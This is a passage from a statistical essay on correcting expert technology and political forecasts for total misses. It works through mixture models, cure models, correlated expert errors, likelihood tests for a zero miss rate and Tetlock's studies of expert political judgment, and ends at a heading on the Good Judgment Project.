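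P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), which corresponds to p. The chance of a flawed argument is e, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is b. If both are one in a thousand, the probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so the total would hardly change if the first were zero, as when a report calls a disaster impossible.

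Their main case was particle colliders. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State had put the risk from one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, and even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. It did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth's having survived natural collisions, and observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw, and their corrected estimate of the risk was lower, under one in a trillion. A collider can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, which is why the formula needs b as well as e. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) later applied the same reasoning to law, arguing that the upper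 limit on the risk from the Large Hadron Collider must mostly reflect the chance of a flawed safety assessment.

Ord and colleagues accept that an undiscovered error could generally make the true probability lower as easily as higher, but not when the forecast is extreme. If an argument yields one in a billion, practically any figure one would give without the argument is higher, and if it yields near-certainty, practically any such figure is lower. The formula handles both cases because it moves the forecast towards b, and it makes no adjustment when b equals p. For example, a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance keeps that chance even if one has misunderstood how the draw works, because the misunderstanding gives no reason to think the draw favours this ticket.

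Ord and colleagues consider the correction unimportant for middling probabilities, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. They were considering careful physics, where perhaps one in a thousand arguments is flawed. Technology forecasts depend on funding, rival methods and unsolved engineering problems, so a miss rate of 10% or 20% is plausible. At e = 0.2 and b = 0.3, a 10% forecast becomes 14%. With miss rates this high, the correction matters across the whole range of probabilities, but the analyst has to get e roughly right. When the correction changes a tiny risk a thousandfold, the change is still large even if the estimate of e is far off.

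### Dates and quantities

For an arrival date or a cost, the mixture applies to the whole distribution:

f(t) = (1 − e) × g(t) + e × h(t)

Here g is the density of the expert's own distribution, shifted later if such experts usually predict too early, and h is a broad density for a miss. The model can therefore also correct for a regular bias. For example, an analyst might multiply every horizon by 1.2 and still assign a 20% probability to a miss.

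The table below compares a mixture with the simple transforms for an expert who gives a technology a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years and a 90% chance within 18, with the forecast following a log-logistic distribution. Both mixture rows use a 20% miss rate. In the first, a missed technology has a constant 2% chance of arriving each year. In the second, it never arrives.

| Correction | 50% by year | 90% by year | 95% by year |
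|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | 22 |
| Horizons multiplied by 1.5 | 15 | 27 | 33 |
| Log odds multiplied by 0.7 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Mixture, slow arrival after a miss | 11 | 37 | 69 |
| Mixture, no arrival after a miss | 11 | never | never |

The mixture moves the median by only a year but more than triples the time to the 95% date. Someone who needs a single best guess could ignore it, but someone deciding how long to keep an old power station in reserve would need to take it into account.

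The models also give different forecasts for overdue technologies. If a technology has not arrived after 20 years, the expert's original distribution gives a 55% chance that it will arrive in the next five. Multiplying the horizons by 1.5 gives 49%, so a shifted forecast still implies that the technology is probably close. The slow-arrival mixture gives 23%, because a long delay is much more likely after a miss than after a hit. By year 20, the probability of a miss in the mixture has risen from 20% to 71%, which implies that the expert was probably wrong about the path to the technology.

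The same form works for physical quantities. Ord and colleagues recall that Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, based on the flow of heat through rock, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was also producing heat. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than a hundred times his upper limit. Raising his estimate by half or doubling the width of his range would not have helped. Only a component spread over several powers of ten would have given the right answer a meaningful probability.

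Statisticians have used this structure since at least 1964, when Peter Huber described data in which a fraction 1 − ε of the observations follow a normal distribution and the remaining fraction ε come from an unknown distribution of gross errors. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, treats Huber's 1964 paper as the founding work of robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when a model is only approximately true. Huber wanted to estimate the centre of the normal part, but a few gross errors can badly distort a plain average. His solution penalizes small deviations by their square but large ones only in proportion to their size, a compromise between the average and the median.

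This mixture is a further reason to estimate a shift from the median ratio of actual to forecast horizon. Suppose experts forecast that each of ten technologies would take 10 years. Eight took 12 years, and two took 60 because the original approach failed. The median ratio is 1.2, which is the right shift for the eight hits, but the average is 2.16. Multiplying new forecasts by 2.16 would overcorrect eight in ten and still leave the other two decades too early.

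Huber could leave h, the distribution of gross errors, unspecified because he only wanted to stop those errors from distorting his estimate. But a forecaster has to specify h to correct the next technology forecast, because that forecast may itself be a gross error.

### When a miss means never

In medicine, the mixture in the table's last row is called a cure model. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, trace it to work by Boag and by Berkson and Gage around 1950. A fraction π of patients will never have the event, such as a relapse, and the rest have it sooner or later. The probability of having had no relapse by time t is

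S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S_u(t)

where S_u is the corresponding probability among patients who are not cured. For a technology, π is the miss rate, and the chance of arrival by year t is (1 − e) × F(t), where F is the expert's cumulative distribution. The curve levels off at 1 − e. For yes/no forecasts this is the special case b = 0, with a ceiling of 80% at e = 0.2 and no floor.

It is hard to tell an event that will never happen from one that hasn't happened yet. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 patients in two groups and stopped observing each patient at a random time between 2 and 3 on an arbitrary scale. The survival curves flattened out, the data passed the standard tests for a plateau and for sufficient follow-up, and a cure model estimated that 56% of one group and 54% of the other would never have the event. But every patient would eventually have had it. The simulated risk rose and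 fell in waves, and observation had stopped while the risk was low. When they moved the cut-off to between 6 and 7, the model still estimated about 25%, although the correct figure was 0%. Funding and interest in a technology can also come in waves, so an analyst who checks old forecasts during a lull could easily count late arrivals as total misses.

Their other criticism is that a cure model doesn't describe what happens instead of the event it tracks. They reanalysed 1,406 leukaemia patients, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A cure model that treated the deaths as patients lost to follow-up suggested that those over 30 were slightly more often cured, at 87% against 84%, though the difference was within the range of chance. A fuller analysis suggested that the older patients were more likely to die before they could relapse. Similarly, a technology project may be cancelled,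 or a rival product may make it pointless. An analyst who counts such projects as still pending will overestimate how many ever arrive, so cancellation should count as a separate outcome.

Saying that a technology will never arrive is a strong claim. *Incorporating the possibility of cure into network meta-analyses* describes an extension in which cured patients keep the ordinary risk of dying from other causes. Similarly, a technology whose expected route has failed may keep a small yearly chance of arriving by a route that nobody on the panel considered. The slow-arrival mixture sets this chance at a constant 2% a year.

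### Choosing the miss rate and the base rate

The obvious way to estimate e is from a record of old forecasts. Without one, an analyst can look at how often similar arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals got the scrutiny that leading ones do. They regard this as a lower bound, since many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Neither figure measures total misses. Most of the errors in the second sample were in rounding or transcription, and a rounding error rarely makes a result worthless.

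Whether an argument is sound is easier to judge when the question is split into three. An argument is sound if its background theory is adequate, its model of the particular case is adequate, and its calculations are correct. For a forecast of commercial fusion power, an analyst might put the chance that the plasma physics is adequate at 98%, that the assumptions about materials and budgets are adequate at 90%, and that the arithmetic is correct at 97%. Multiplying these gives an 86% chance that the argument is sound, which leaves a 14% chance of a flaw. The three numbers are only judgements, but readers can see from them where the doubt comes from, and can dispute each one more easily than they could dispute the 14% alone.

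The base rate b should be how often the predicted event happens when the expert's reasoning is worthless, which is hard to observe. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea of the chance of catastrophe given a flawed safety argument. Technology forecasters are somewhat better off because they can count how often comparable proposals succeeded, though they still have to decide which proposals are comparable.

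A single miss rate for all forecasts may also be too simple. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, describe a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. A surprising report then lowers the probability that the source is reliable. Suppose 10% of comparable technologies succeed, and an expert with a 20% miss rate says flatly that this one will. A reliable expert would say so only 10% of the time, while a coin-flipper would say so half the time. The probability of a miss therefore rises to 56%, and the technology's chance of success is 50%. The formula with e fixed at 20% would have given 82%. If 70% of comparable technologies succeed, the probability of a miss falls to 15%, and the chance of success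 is 95%, close to the 94% from the fixed formula. Surprising forecasts therefore call for a higher miss rate than conventional ones, at least if missed forecasts are scattered as widely as coin flips.

In the same paper, Collins and colleagues describe a rival model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere that allows for sources worse than a coin flip, such as a used-car dealer whose recommendation is evidence against the car. If some technology forecasts are sales pitches like this, a mixture with a plain base rate corrects them too little.

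By choosing both e and b, an analyst can seemingly reach any conclusion about a single forecast. To turn a 90% forecast into 50%, she can set e at 67% with a base rate of 30%, or at 50% with a base rate of 10%. The only defence is to fix e and b before seeing the forecast. She has less freedom if she must use the same values for many forecasts. With e = 0.2 and b = 0.3, for example, she predicts about 15 failures among every hundred forecasts of 99%, so a record of only two failures would be strong evidence against her choice. The log-odds transform also has two free numbers, so neither method has an advantage in this respect.

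Disputes about high forecasts are mostly about the miss rate, e, because the base rate, b, has less effect on the answer. For a 95% forecast with a base rate of 30%, raising e by ten points lowers the answer by 6.5 points, while at a miss rate of 20%, raising b by ten points adds only 2. For forecasts near zero, the answer is close to the floor, which depends only on the product of e and b. If e could be between 10% and 30% and b between 10% and 50%, a 95% forecast becomes about 70% to 90%, and a 2% forecast becomes 3% to 16%. An analyst who can't narrow the ranges for e and b should publish them with the result.

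### Independent and shared misses

Suppose five experts forecast whether a technology will work, and each has a 20% chance of a total miss. The evidence supports a 90% chance of success, and every expert who understands the evidence gives that forecast.

If the misses are independent, typically one of the five experts will be wrong for reasons the others don't share. Suppose she answers 30% and the other four answer 90%. Her miss pulls the panel's average down to 78%, which is too low. Extremizing with an exponent of about 1.74 raises it back to 90%, which is also the median. Four people who had missed independently would be unlikely to give the same number, so their agreement is good evidence that they are hits. The chance that all five have missed is 1 in 3,125.

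Now suppose the misses are shared because all five rely on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. All five say 90% either way, so pooling leaves the forecast at 90%. If the base rate of 30% applies when the assumption is false, the right forecast is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. A panel showing 90% should therefore move down to 78%, whereas in the first case a panel showing 78% should move up to 90%.

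Robust averaging helps only when misses are independent. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, recall Francis Galton's 1907 report of a contest in which some 800 visitors to an English fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. A few guesses of zero or a million pounds would have distorted the average but left the median unchanged. But if every visitor had seen a sign wrongly listing the ox's weight as 2,000 pounds, the median would probably have been wrong too.

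The standard way to measure shared error is the correlation ρ between any two experts' errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. When every pair has the same correlation, k experts are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent experts, which can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, according to *Odds Law* (2026), a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent voters. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) works out a more extreme case, twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging cuts their random noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's, but for removing bias the twelve are worth only 1.1. The panel's answers become steadier without becoming much more accurate. Panels of language models are no exception. *Shared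 Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which different models' errors were correlated, and more strongly so among the more capable models.

Correlation alone doesn't show whether a panel is prone to shared misses, however. A theorem in *Odds Law* covers voters whose votes are independent given their common circumstances. As the committee grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the chance that those circumstances push the average voter's accuracy below 50%. For example, two large committees might each have members who are right 80% of the time on average. In the first, accuracy is 95% on half the questions and 65% on the other half. In the second, it is 83% on most questions but drops to 15% on one question in twenty. The correlation between two members is 0.14 in both. As the committees grow, the first committee's majority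 becomes practically always right, but the second's remains wrong on one question in twenty. Only the second committee needs a mixture correction, with a miss rate of about 5%.

Software that reads biology papers provides a measured case. *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale from text mining* compared such programs' output with human readings of 1,800 extracted statements. One program reported that two proteins bind to each other, citing ten sentences in ten publications, and all ten extractions were wrong. The papers described a statistical association, and the program took "association" to mean a physical bond. A model that treated every mention as independent evidence fitted the data badly, because even statements with many mentions never became fully reliable. A model with two error rates did much better. In it, the chance that a statement with k mentions is wrong is

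e_syst + (1 − e_syst) × e_rand^k

where e_rand is the rate of random errors and e_syst the rate of systematic ones. The second term shrinks quickly as mentions accumulate, while the first stays. For one program, mentions beyond the second added little if no other program had found the same statement. When other programs had found it too, reliability kept rising with the number of mentions. Agreement between differently built programs was therefore worth more than repetition by one, though some mistakes fooled four of them at once.

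The same split determines the order of the steps for a panel of technology experts. An analyst should first combine the forecasts in a way that resists individual misses, then extremize if the experts hold separate evidence, and apply the shared miss rate last. For five forecasts of 90%, extremizing with an exponent of 1.5 gives 96%, and then applying e = 0.2 and b = 0.3 gives 83%. In the opposite order, applying the miss rate lowers each forecast to 78%, and extremizing raises the result to 87%, above the 86% ceiling. An exponent of 3 would raise it to 98%, which leaves almost no room for a shared miss.

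The miss rate used in the last step should cover only the misses that experts share. Suppose each expert has a 20% chance of a miss, and 15 of those 20 percentage points come from a common assumption. Taking the median removes most of the effect of the other 5 points, so the final correction uses 15%. This lowers the median forecast of a five-expert panel from 90% to 81%.

Adding more experts of the same kind doesn't reduce that 15%, but adding a different line of reasoning can. Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent safety argument makes it less likely that every argument is flawed. Suppose one group forecasts the cost of a battery by extending the historical price trend, another adds up the costs of materials and manufacturing, and both give a 90% chance that the cost will fall below some threshold. If each method has a 20% chance of being worthless and the two fail independently,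 both fail only 4% of the time. The corrected forecast is then at least 88%, compared with 78% for either method alone.

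## Which data can tell the two explanations apart

Suppose a panel's 90% forecasts come true 78% of the time. The panel may be consistently overconfident, so that each of those events had a 78% chance. Or four in five of the events may have had the forecast 90% chance and the rest only 30%, which also averages out to 78%. If the outcomes are independent, and the analyst knows only what the panel said and what happened, any given record is as likely under one explanation as under the other, so collecting more such forecasts won't help to tell them apart.

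The problem is the same at every stated probability. A mixture with a constant miss rate e turns p into (1 − e)p + eb, which is a rising straight line, and a recalibration curve can have the same shape. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) makes the general point that single yes/no outcomes cannot distinguish a mixture of two fixed probabilities from one probability in between. Outcome percentiles don't help, because *Combining Predictive Distributions* proves that for yes/no events, evenly distributed percentiles are equivalent to ordinary calibration.

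Isolated yes/no forecasts can still rule out extremizing. If experts give each of 40 events a 90% chance, extremizing with an exponent of 1.5 implies one or two failures, while the mixture implies about nine. Such forecasts can also rule out particular recalibration curves. If experts give each of 100 events a 99% chance, a log-odds curve with a slope of 0.7 implies about four failures, while the mixture implies 15. But 15 failures would not show that total misses exist, since the experts could be regularly overconfident in a way that a log-odds curve doesn't fit. The 2018 paper cites a result that a mixture of two logistic curves is identifiable if the predictor takes at least seven different values. That result assumes that each group follows a logistic curve, which is part of what is in dispute.

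Three kinds of data can help tell the two explanations apart: groups of related outcomes, features known in advance that predict a miss, and outcomes that are dates or quantities. The choice between them matters when several outcomes depend on the same assumption, or when a deadline has passed and someone must decide whether to keep waiting. It makes no practical difference for a single yes/no question, because both explanations give a probability of 78%.

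### Several outcomes in one field

Suppose an analyst has three 90% forecasts from each of many fields. Under regular overconfidence, each event has a 78% chance, whether or not the others happen. Under shared misses, one field in five rests on a false assumption, and each of its three events has a 30% chance.

| Events that happen, out of three | Regular overconfidence | One field in five missed | Fields vary smoothly |
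|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 59% | 59% |
| 2 | 40% | 23% | 22% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 12% |
| 0 | 1% | 7% | 6% |

Fields in which everything fails are about seven times as common with shared misses as with independent errors. Two forecasts per field would reveal some clustering, but not the miss rate. A 20% miss rate with success rates of 90% and 30% produces each pair of outcomes exactly as often as a 10% miss rate with success rates of 86% and 6%. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) explains that two outcomes per field give only two independent frequencies, while the model has three unknowns. At least three outcomes per field are therefore needed, a condition that *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies to repeated judgements by language models.

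Three forecasts per field are enough only if there are two classes of field. In the table's last column, success rates instead vary continuously from field to field, with the same average and variance as in the mixture, and the results are almost identical. With ten forecasts per field, the difference would be visible. The mixture would produce one cluster of fields with about nine successes and another with about three, with few fields in between, while continuous variation would leave no gap.

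### Features known in advance

An analyst can also record features that might predict a miss, such as whether a technology depends on a single untested method. Wu and Griffin (2026) do something similar with economic forecasts in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*. They measure eight features of each forecast distribution, including its spread and skewness, and use a neural network to predict the correction from them before the outcome is known. In their simulations, this method gave the largest improvement in log score when the type of error switched back and forth.

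If forecasts with the feature have a 40% miss rate and the others 10%, events given 90% will happen 66% of the time in the first group and 84% in the second. A single recalibration curve could not fit both groups, but a separate curve for each could. A stronger test is whether forecasts in the suspect group contain any information. If they are all total misses, events given 90% will happen no more often than events given 30%. If the experts are merely overconfident, the 90% events will still happen more often. The analyst has to choose the features before looking at the outcomes, because in hindsight almost any failed technology seems to have depended on one doubtful method.

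### Patterns in the outcome percentiles

Forecasts of dates and quantities show how far off the expert was. For each forecast, the analyst finds the outcome percentile, which is the percentile of the expert's stated distribution at which the true value fell. If the experts are calibrated, a histogram of these percentiles is flat. If they are not, Wu and Griffin show that its height at any point is the true probability density there divided by the stated density.

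The table gives the share of outcomes in each part of the expert's stated distribution, assuming normally distributed errors. In the shift row, outcomes are higher than forecast by 0.4 of the expert's standard deviation. In the overconfidence row, outcomes are 1.29 times as spread out as the expert stated, and in the timidity row they are two-thirds as spread out. In the mixture row, one forecast in five is a miss, and the outcomes of misses are five times as spread out as the expert stated.

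| Pattern | Lowest 1% | 1–10% | 10–50% | 50–90% | 90–99% | Highest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 1% | 9% | 40% | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| Shift | 0% | 4% | 30% | 47% | 16% | 3% |
| Overconfidence | 4% | 12% | 34% | 34% | 12% | 4% |
| Timidity | 0% | 3% | 47% | 47% | 3% | 0% |
| Mixture | 7% | 9% | 34% | 34% | 9% | 7% |

A shift tilts the histogram. General overconfidence produces a gradual U shape, while underconfidence, which is expected when calibrated experts' forecasts are averaged, produces a hump. A mixture leaves the middle nearly flat and adds spikes at the ends. For arrival dates, the spike will mostly be at the late end, because a technology whose approach has failed rarely arrives early. This can look like a shift towards later dates, but a shift also empties the early end of the histogram, while a mixture lowers it only slightly.

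A histogram with ten equal bars would show little of the difference between overconfidence and a mixture. Both put 16% of outcomes in each end bar, and the bars next to those each hold 9.7% under overconfidence and 8.7% under the mixture. The two differ more in the extreme tails, where the mixture puts 5.4% of outcomes below the expert's 0.1% point, compared with 0.8% for overconfidence.

Experts rarely state such extreme points. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) describes how to build a histogram from a few reported percentiles, with one bar for each gap between them. If an expert gives only 10%, 50% and 90% values, there are four bars, and none can show a spike in the outermost 1%. The alternative is to fit a full distribution. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) fitted a shifted log-logistic distribution to each expert's three values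 to calculate log scores, and found every expert's ranges too narrow. With a fitted distribution, though, the tails are the analyst's assumption, and if they are too thin, ordinary errors will look like total misses.

The assumed shape of regular errors matters just as much. If outcomes follow the table's mixture, the best-fitting single normal curve scores 0.32 worse per forecast on the log score, so thirty outcomes would usually be enough to reject it. But a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is a standard bell curve with heavy tails, scores only 0.02 worse. Even a hundred outcomes would typically favour the mixture over it by a likelihood ratio of only about ten to one. The choice between these two hardly matters for correcting the next forecast, because both allow for an enormous error. An analyst would still need clustered outcomes, or features that predict misses,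 to show that misses are a separate class.

### Running a fair test

Before fitting any model, the analyst should decide which forecasts to include and how to judge ambiguous outcomes. The comparison should include the unchanged forecasts, a shift, a shift combined with a change of spread, a flexible recalibration curve and a mixture. The flexible curve is needed because a simple one may perform worse than the mixture only because it is too rigid. In Wu and Griffin's simulations, a beta curve could not correct a histogram with several peaks, but a spline, which joins many short curves, could.

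A flexible recalibration curve can also reproduce the mixture's spikes, so the two differ mainly in how they treat narrow and wide forecasts. The curve stretches each forecast in proportion to its stated range, whereas a mixture can give all misses the same broad distribution, however narrow the expert's range was. Telling them apart therefore requires forecasts from experts who differ in their stated confidence.

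The next step is to fit each model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the known outcomes most probable. The mixture is harder to fit because nobody knows which forecasts were misses. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they don't know which patients are cured, and *A multiple imputation approach to distinguish curative from life-prolonging effects* (2024) describes the usual solution, the expectation-maximization algorithm. The algorithm starts with a guess at the miss rate. It then calculates the probability that each forecast was a miss, re-estimates the parameters using those probabilities as weights, and repeats these two steps.

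For example, suppose the miss distribution has a quarter of the density of the hit distribution for eight of ten outcomes, and 400 times the density for the other two. Starting from a miss rate of 10%, the algorithm gives each of the eight a 2.7% chance of being a miss and each of the two a 98% chance. These average 22%, which becomes the new miss rate. The next rounds give 25% and 26%, and the estimate settles at 26.5%. This is above 20% because a worthless forecast sometimes lands near the truth by luck.

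The analyst should then score the models on outcomes not used to fit them, leaving out whole fields or periods at a time. Otherwise, outcomes with a common cause can end up in both the fitting and test data, which makes the test too easy. Leaving out all of robotics, or all forecasts made in the 1990s, shows whether a correction works in new circumstances.

The analyst then compares the two corrections by their average log scores on the held-out outcomes. Wu and Griffin show that a correction's gain on a forecast is the logarithm of its fitted histogram's height at the outcome percentile. With the table's mixture, an outcome between the 10% and 90% points lowers the log score by about 0.16, and one in the outermost 1% raises it by about 2. The mixture therefore loses a little on most forecasts and gains a lot on a few. A held-out period that happens to contain no misses will lower the mixture's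 score even if the mixture is correct, so the analyst should report how many extreme outcomes each period contained.

Some datasets are too small to hold out whole fields for testing. An alternative is the Bayesian information criterion, which Guthrie and Franck use to compare models and which penalizes each extra parameter. Under their version, a two-parameter recalibration has to raise the log likelihood by more than ln n (3.6 for n = 38 forecasts) to beat the unchanged forecasts.

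### Testing whether the miss rate is zero

The usual test of whether an extra parameter is needed doubles the gain in log likelihood and compares the result with 3.84, the 5% cut-off of a chi-squared distribution. That cut-off is meant for estimates that can err in either direction, but a miss rate cannot be negative. If the true rate is zero, the estimate can only be too high or exactly right.

*Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (Brazzale and Mameli, 2022) reviews how the test statistic behaves when there are no misses. In the standard case, where the analyst knows the hit and miss distributions exactly, half of all large samples give an estimate of zero for e and no gain in fit. The correct 5% cut-off is then 2.71, so an analyst using 3.84 would overlook some real evidence of misses. If the analyst also has to estimate the miss distribution, 3.84 can be too low. With e at zero,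 the base rate b has no effect on the predictions, so the analyst is in effect trying every value of b and keeping the one that fits the data best. For some normal mixtures with unknown variances, the test statistic grows without limit as the sample grows, even when there are no misses.

The half-and-half rule can fail even when the distributions are known. *Non-standard boundary behaviour in two-component mixture models* (Battey, McCullagh and Xiang, 2024) studies a narrow normal distribution mixed with a heavy-tailed one. The estimated weight of the heavy-tailed part is above zero only if the ratio of its density to the normal density, averaged over the outcomes, exceeds 1. When there are no misses, this becomes less likely as the sample grows. For a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, the paper's approximation suggests a chance of about 10% at 38 outcomes, rather than the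 50% the rule gives. When the estimate is positive, it is largely because of the single most extreme outcome.

Under the same averaging rule, one forecast can determine whether the estimated miss rate is zero. Suppose the hit and miss distributions are those in the table, and 29 of 30 outcomes fall within two standard deviations of their forecasts. If the remaining outcome is three standard deviations away, the estimated miss rate will typically be zero. If it is four standard deviations away, the estimate will be positive.

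A parametric bootstrap, which Brazzale and Mameli mention as a remedy, avoids relying on a standard cut-off. The analyst fits the model without misses, uses it to simulate thousands of datasets of the same size, and fits both that model and the mixture to each one. If the mixture improves the fit as much as it did on the real data in only 1% of the simulations, that is good evidence against the model without misses. The simulated outcomes need to be correlated within fields in the same way as the real ones, or shared errors will again be mistaken for misses.

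### Forecasts that have not come due

Many technologies in an old set of forecasts will not have arrived yet. If the analyst drops them, only the successes remain, and the experts look less optimistic than they were. Counting them all as misses makes the miss rate too high. The standard solution is to treat them as censored: the analyst knows only that the arrival date is later than today. After t years, such a forecast contributes the probability of no arrival so far,

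(1 − e)(1 − G(t)) + e(1 − H(t))

where G and H are the cumulative distributions for hits and misses.

Suppose again that an expert gives a technology a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years and a 90% chance within 18, and that it has not arrived after 12 years. The chance of a wait this long is 34% if the forecast is a hit, and 78% if it is a miss and the technology has a 2% chance of arriving each year. With a starting miss rate of 20%, the probability that this forecast is a miss is now 37%. The forecast should therefore count as 37% a miss and 63% a late hit.

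Until enough time has passed, an event that is late looks the same as one that will never happen, as with Putter and Andersen's simulated patients. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, cite a reanalysis of six cancer trials in which early estimates of average survival could be substantially higher or lower than later ones. They recommend asking specialists whether a cure is plausible, checking whether the survival curve has levelled off, and only then applying a numerical rule.

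One such rule accepts a cure model only if the estimated cured share is above 2.5% and the share of uncured patients still without the event is less than 5% of the share of all patients still without it. For technologies, the cured share is the share that will never arrive. With the same expert and a 20% chance of "never", the second condition is not met until year 34. An analyst may therefore have to wait more than three decades to estimate how many technologies with a ten-year median forecast will never arrive. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) separates estimating how long a wait is needed from testing whether the wait so far has been long enough.

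### The nearest published comparison

No published study appears to have compared a shift, a recalibration curve and a hit-or-miss mixture on held-out expert technology forecasts. The closest study, Machete's *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011), used the Bank of England's forecasts of British inflation from 1993 to 2005, 44 for each lead time. Machete mixed each forecast with the general distribution of inflation over roughly the same years and adjusted the spread of the Bank's distribution. He fitted the mixing weight and the spread adjustment with one forecast left out at a time.

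Fitting a narrow and a broad distribution together keeps outliers from inflating the estimated spread of the other forecasts. If 43 forecasts are off by one point and one is off by ten, the best single normal curve has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, nearly twice what fits the other 43. A mixture can assign the outlier to the broad distribution and fit the narrow one to the rest.

Before the correction, only 30% of the Bank's forecasts for three quarters ahead were sharper than the general distribution of inflation, compared with about 75% afterward. The corrected forecasts also matched the overall distribution of inflation better, though their outcome percentiles hardly changed.

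This is weak evidence for total misses. Machete compared the mixture with the Bank's forecasts as issued, not with a version in which only the spread had changed. The Bank's ranges were too wide, so narrowing them may account for much of the gain. The broad distribution also came from 1992–2004 data, which include most of the outcomes it was helping to predict. Leaving out one quarter still keeps the neighbouring quarters in the fitting data.

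### How many forecasts are enough

Even a well-designed test needs many resolved forecasts. Suppose an analyst has 38, the number in one tournament on AI progress, and knows for certain that four were total misses. The estimated miss rate is 10.5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 25%. With a base rate of 30%, a forecast of 95% would be corrected to 93% at the low end of that interval and 79% at the high end. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points on either side would take around 145 independent forecasts, and narrowing it to three points would take about 400.

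The interval is valid only if the misses were independent. If the 38 questions came from eight fields, and all four misses were in one field whose forecasts relied on a false assumption, the analyst has seen a shared miss in only one of eight fields. The 95% interval for the share of fields with a shared miss then runs from 0.3% to 53%.

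## Evidence from geopolitical forecasting tournaments

Few collections of technology forecasts contain the hundreds of resolved questions needed for a reliable correction. Collections of political forecasts come closer, because many political questions resolve within months. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting political forecasts from experts in the 1980s. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to compete at political forecasting.

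### Events that experts called impossible

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported on 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. By 2003 they had given him about 82,000 forecasts. On a typical question, the expert gave a probability to each of three possible outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. Experts answered questions inside and outside their specialities.

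On average, the experts' forecasts were little if any more accurate than giving every outcome one chance in three, and less accurate than simple rules that extrapolate recent trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-read outsiders. About 15% of the events that experts called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

A log-odds transform can't correct these extreme forecasts, because it leaves 0% and 100% unchanged whatever its slope and shift. A mixture model can, and it turns 0% into 15% and 100% into 75% when its miss rate is 40% and its base rate is 37.5%. Two free parameters can fit any two end points, so the fit alone isn't evidence for the model. But the base rate is close to one in three, which is how often an outcome picked at random from three would happen, as one would expect if the missed forecasts were worthless.

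Regular overconfidence could still explain the results, since a free-form recalibration curve could have the same end points. Some experts may also have written 0% when they meant 2% or 3%, although rounding accounts for only a small part of the 15%. In practice, the correction is large and is the same under either explanation. Replacing "certain" with 75% cuts the expected Brier score of those forecasts from 0.25 to 0.19 and yields an infinite gain on the log score.

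### How far the experts' excuses helped

Tetlock rescored the forecasts to allow for experts' explanations of their failures. Someone who often warned of wars that never came could say that a false alarm does less harm than an unforeseen war, so Tetlock reduced the penalty for whichever error an expert considered less serious. He adjusted for difficulty, since it is easier to forecast that a stable democracy will hold its next election than to forecast the next coup in a less stable country. He also allowed for disputes about what had happened.

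Philip Tetlock's most generous scoring adjustment gave experts credit for being almost right. Suppose an expert had given a 90% chance that Quebec would vote to leave Canada in 1995, when the proposal lost by about one percentage point. The squared error is 0.9², or 0.81. If the scorer counts the narrow defeat as 0.3 instead of 0, the error falls to (0.9 − 0.3)², or 0.36.

These adjustments mattered most for Tetlock's comparison of "hedgehogs", experts who explained most events through one big idea, with "foxes", who drew on many. The foxes were better calibrated. The adjustments narrowed the gap, but closed it only if Tetlock accepted the hedgehogs' excuses on very charitable terms.

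Two of the excuses correspond to the two accounts of expert error. Experts who say the event is still coming and only the timing was off are claiming that a shift would have fixed the forecast. Those who blame an unforeseeable shock are describing something like a total miss. These excuses can't show which error is more common, because experts offered them mainly when they had been wrong and rarely volunteered that a correct forecast had nearly failed. A fairer check would set a rule in advance, such as counting a forecast as early only if the event happens within twice the stated horizon.

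### The Good Judgment Project

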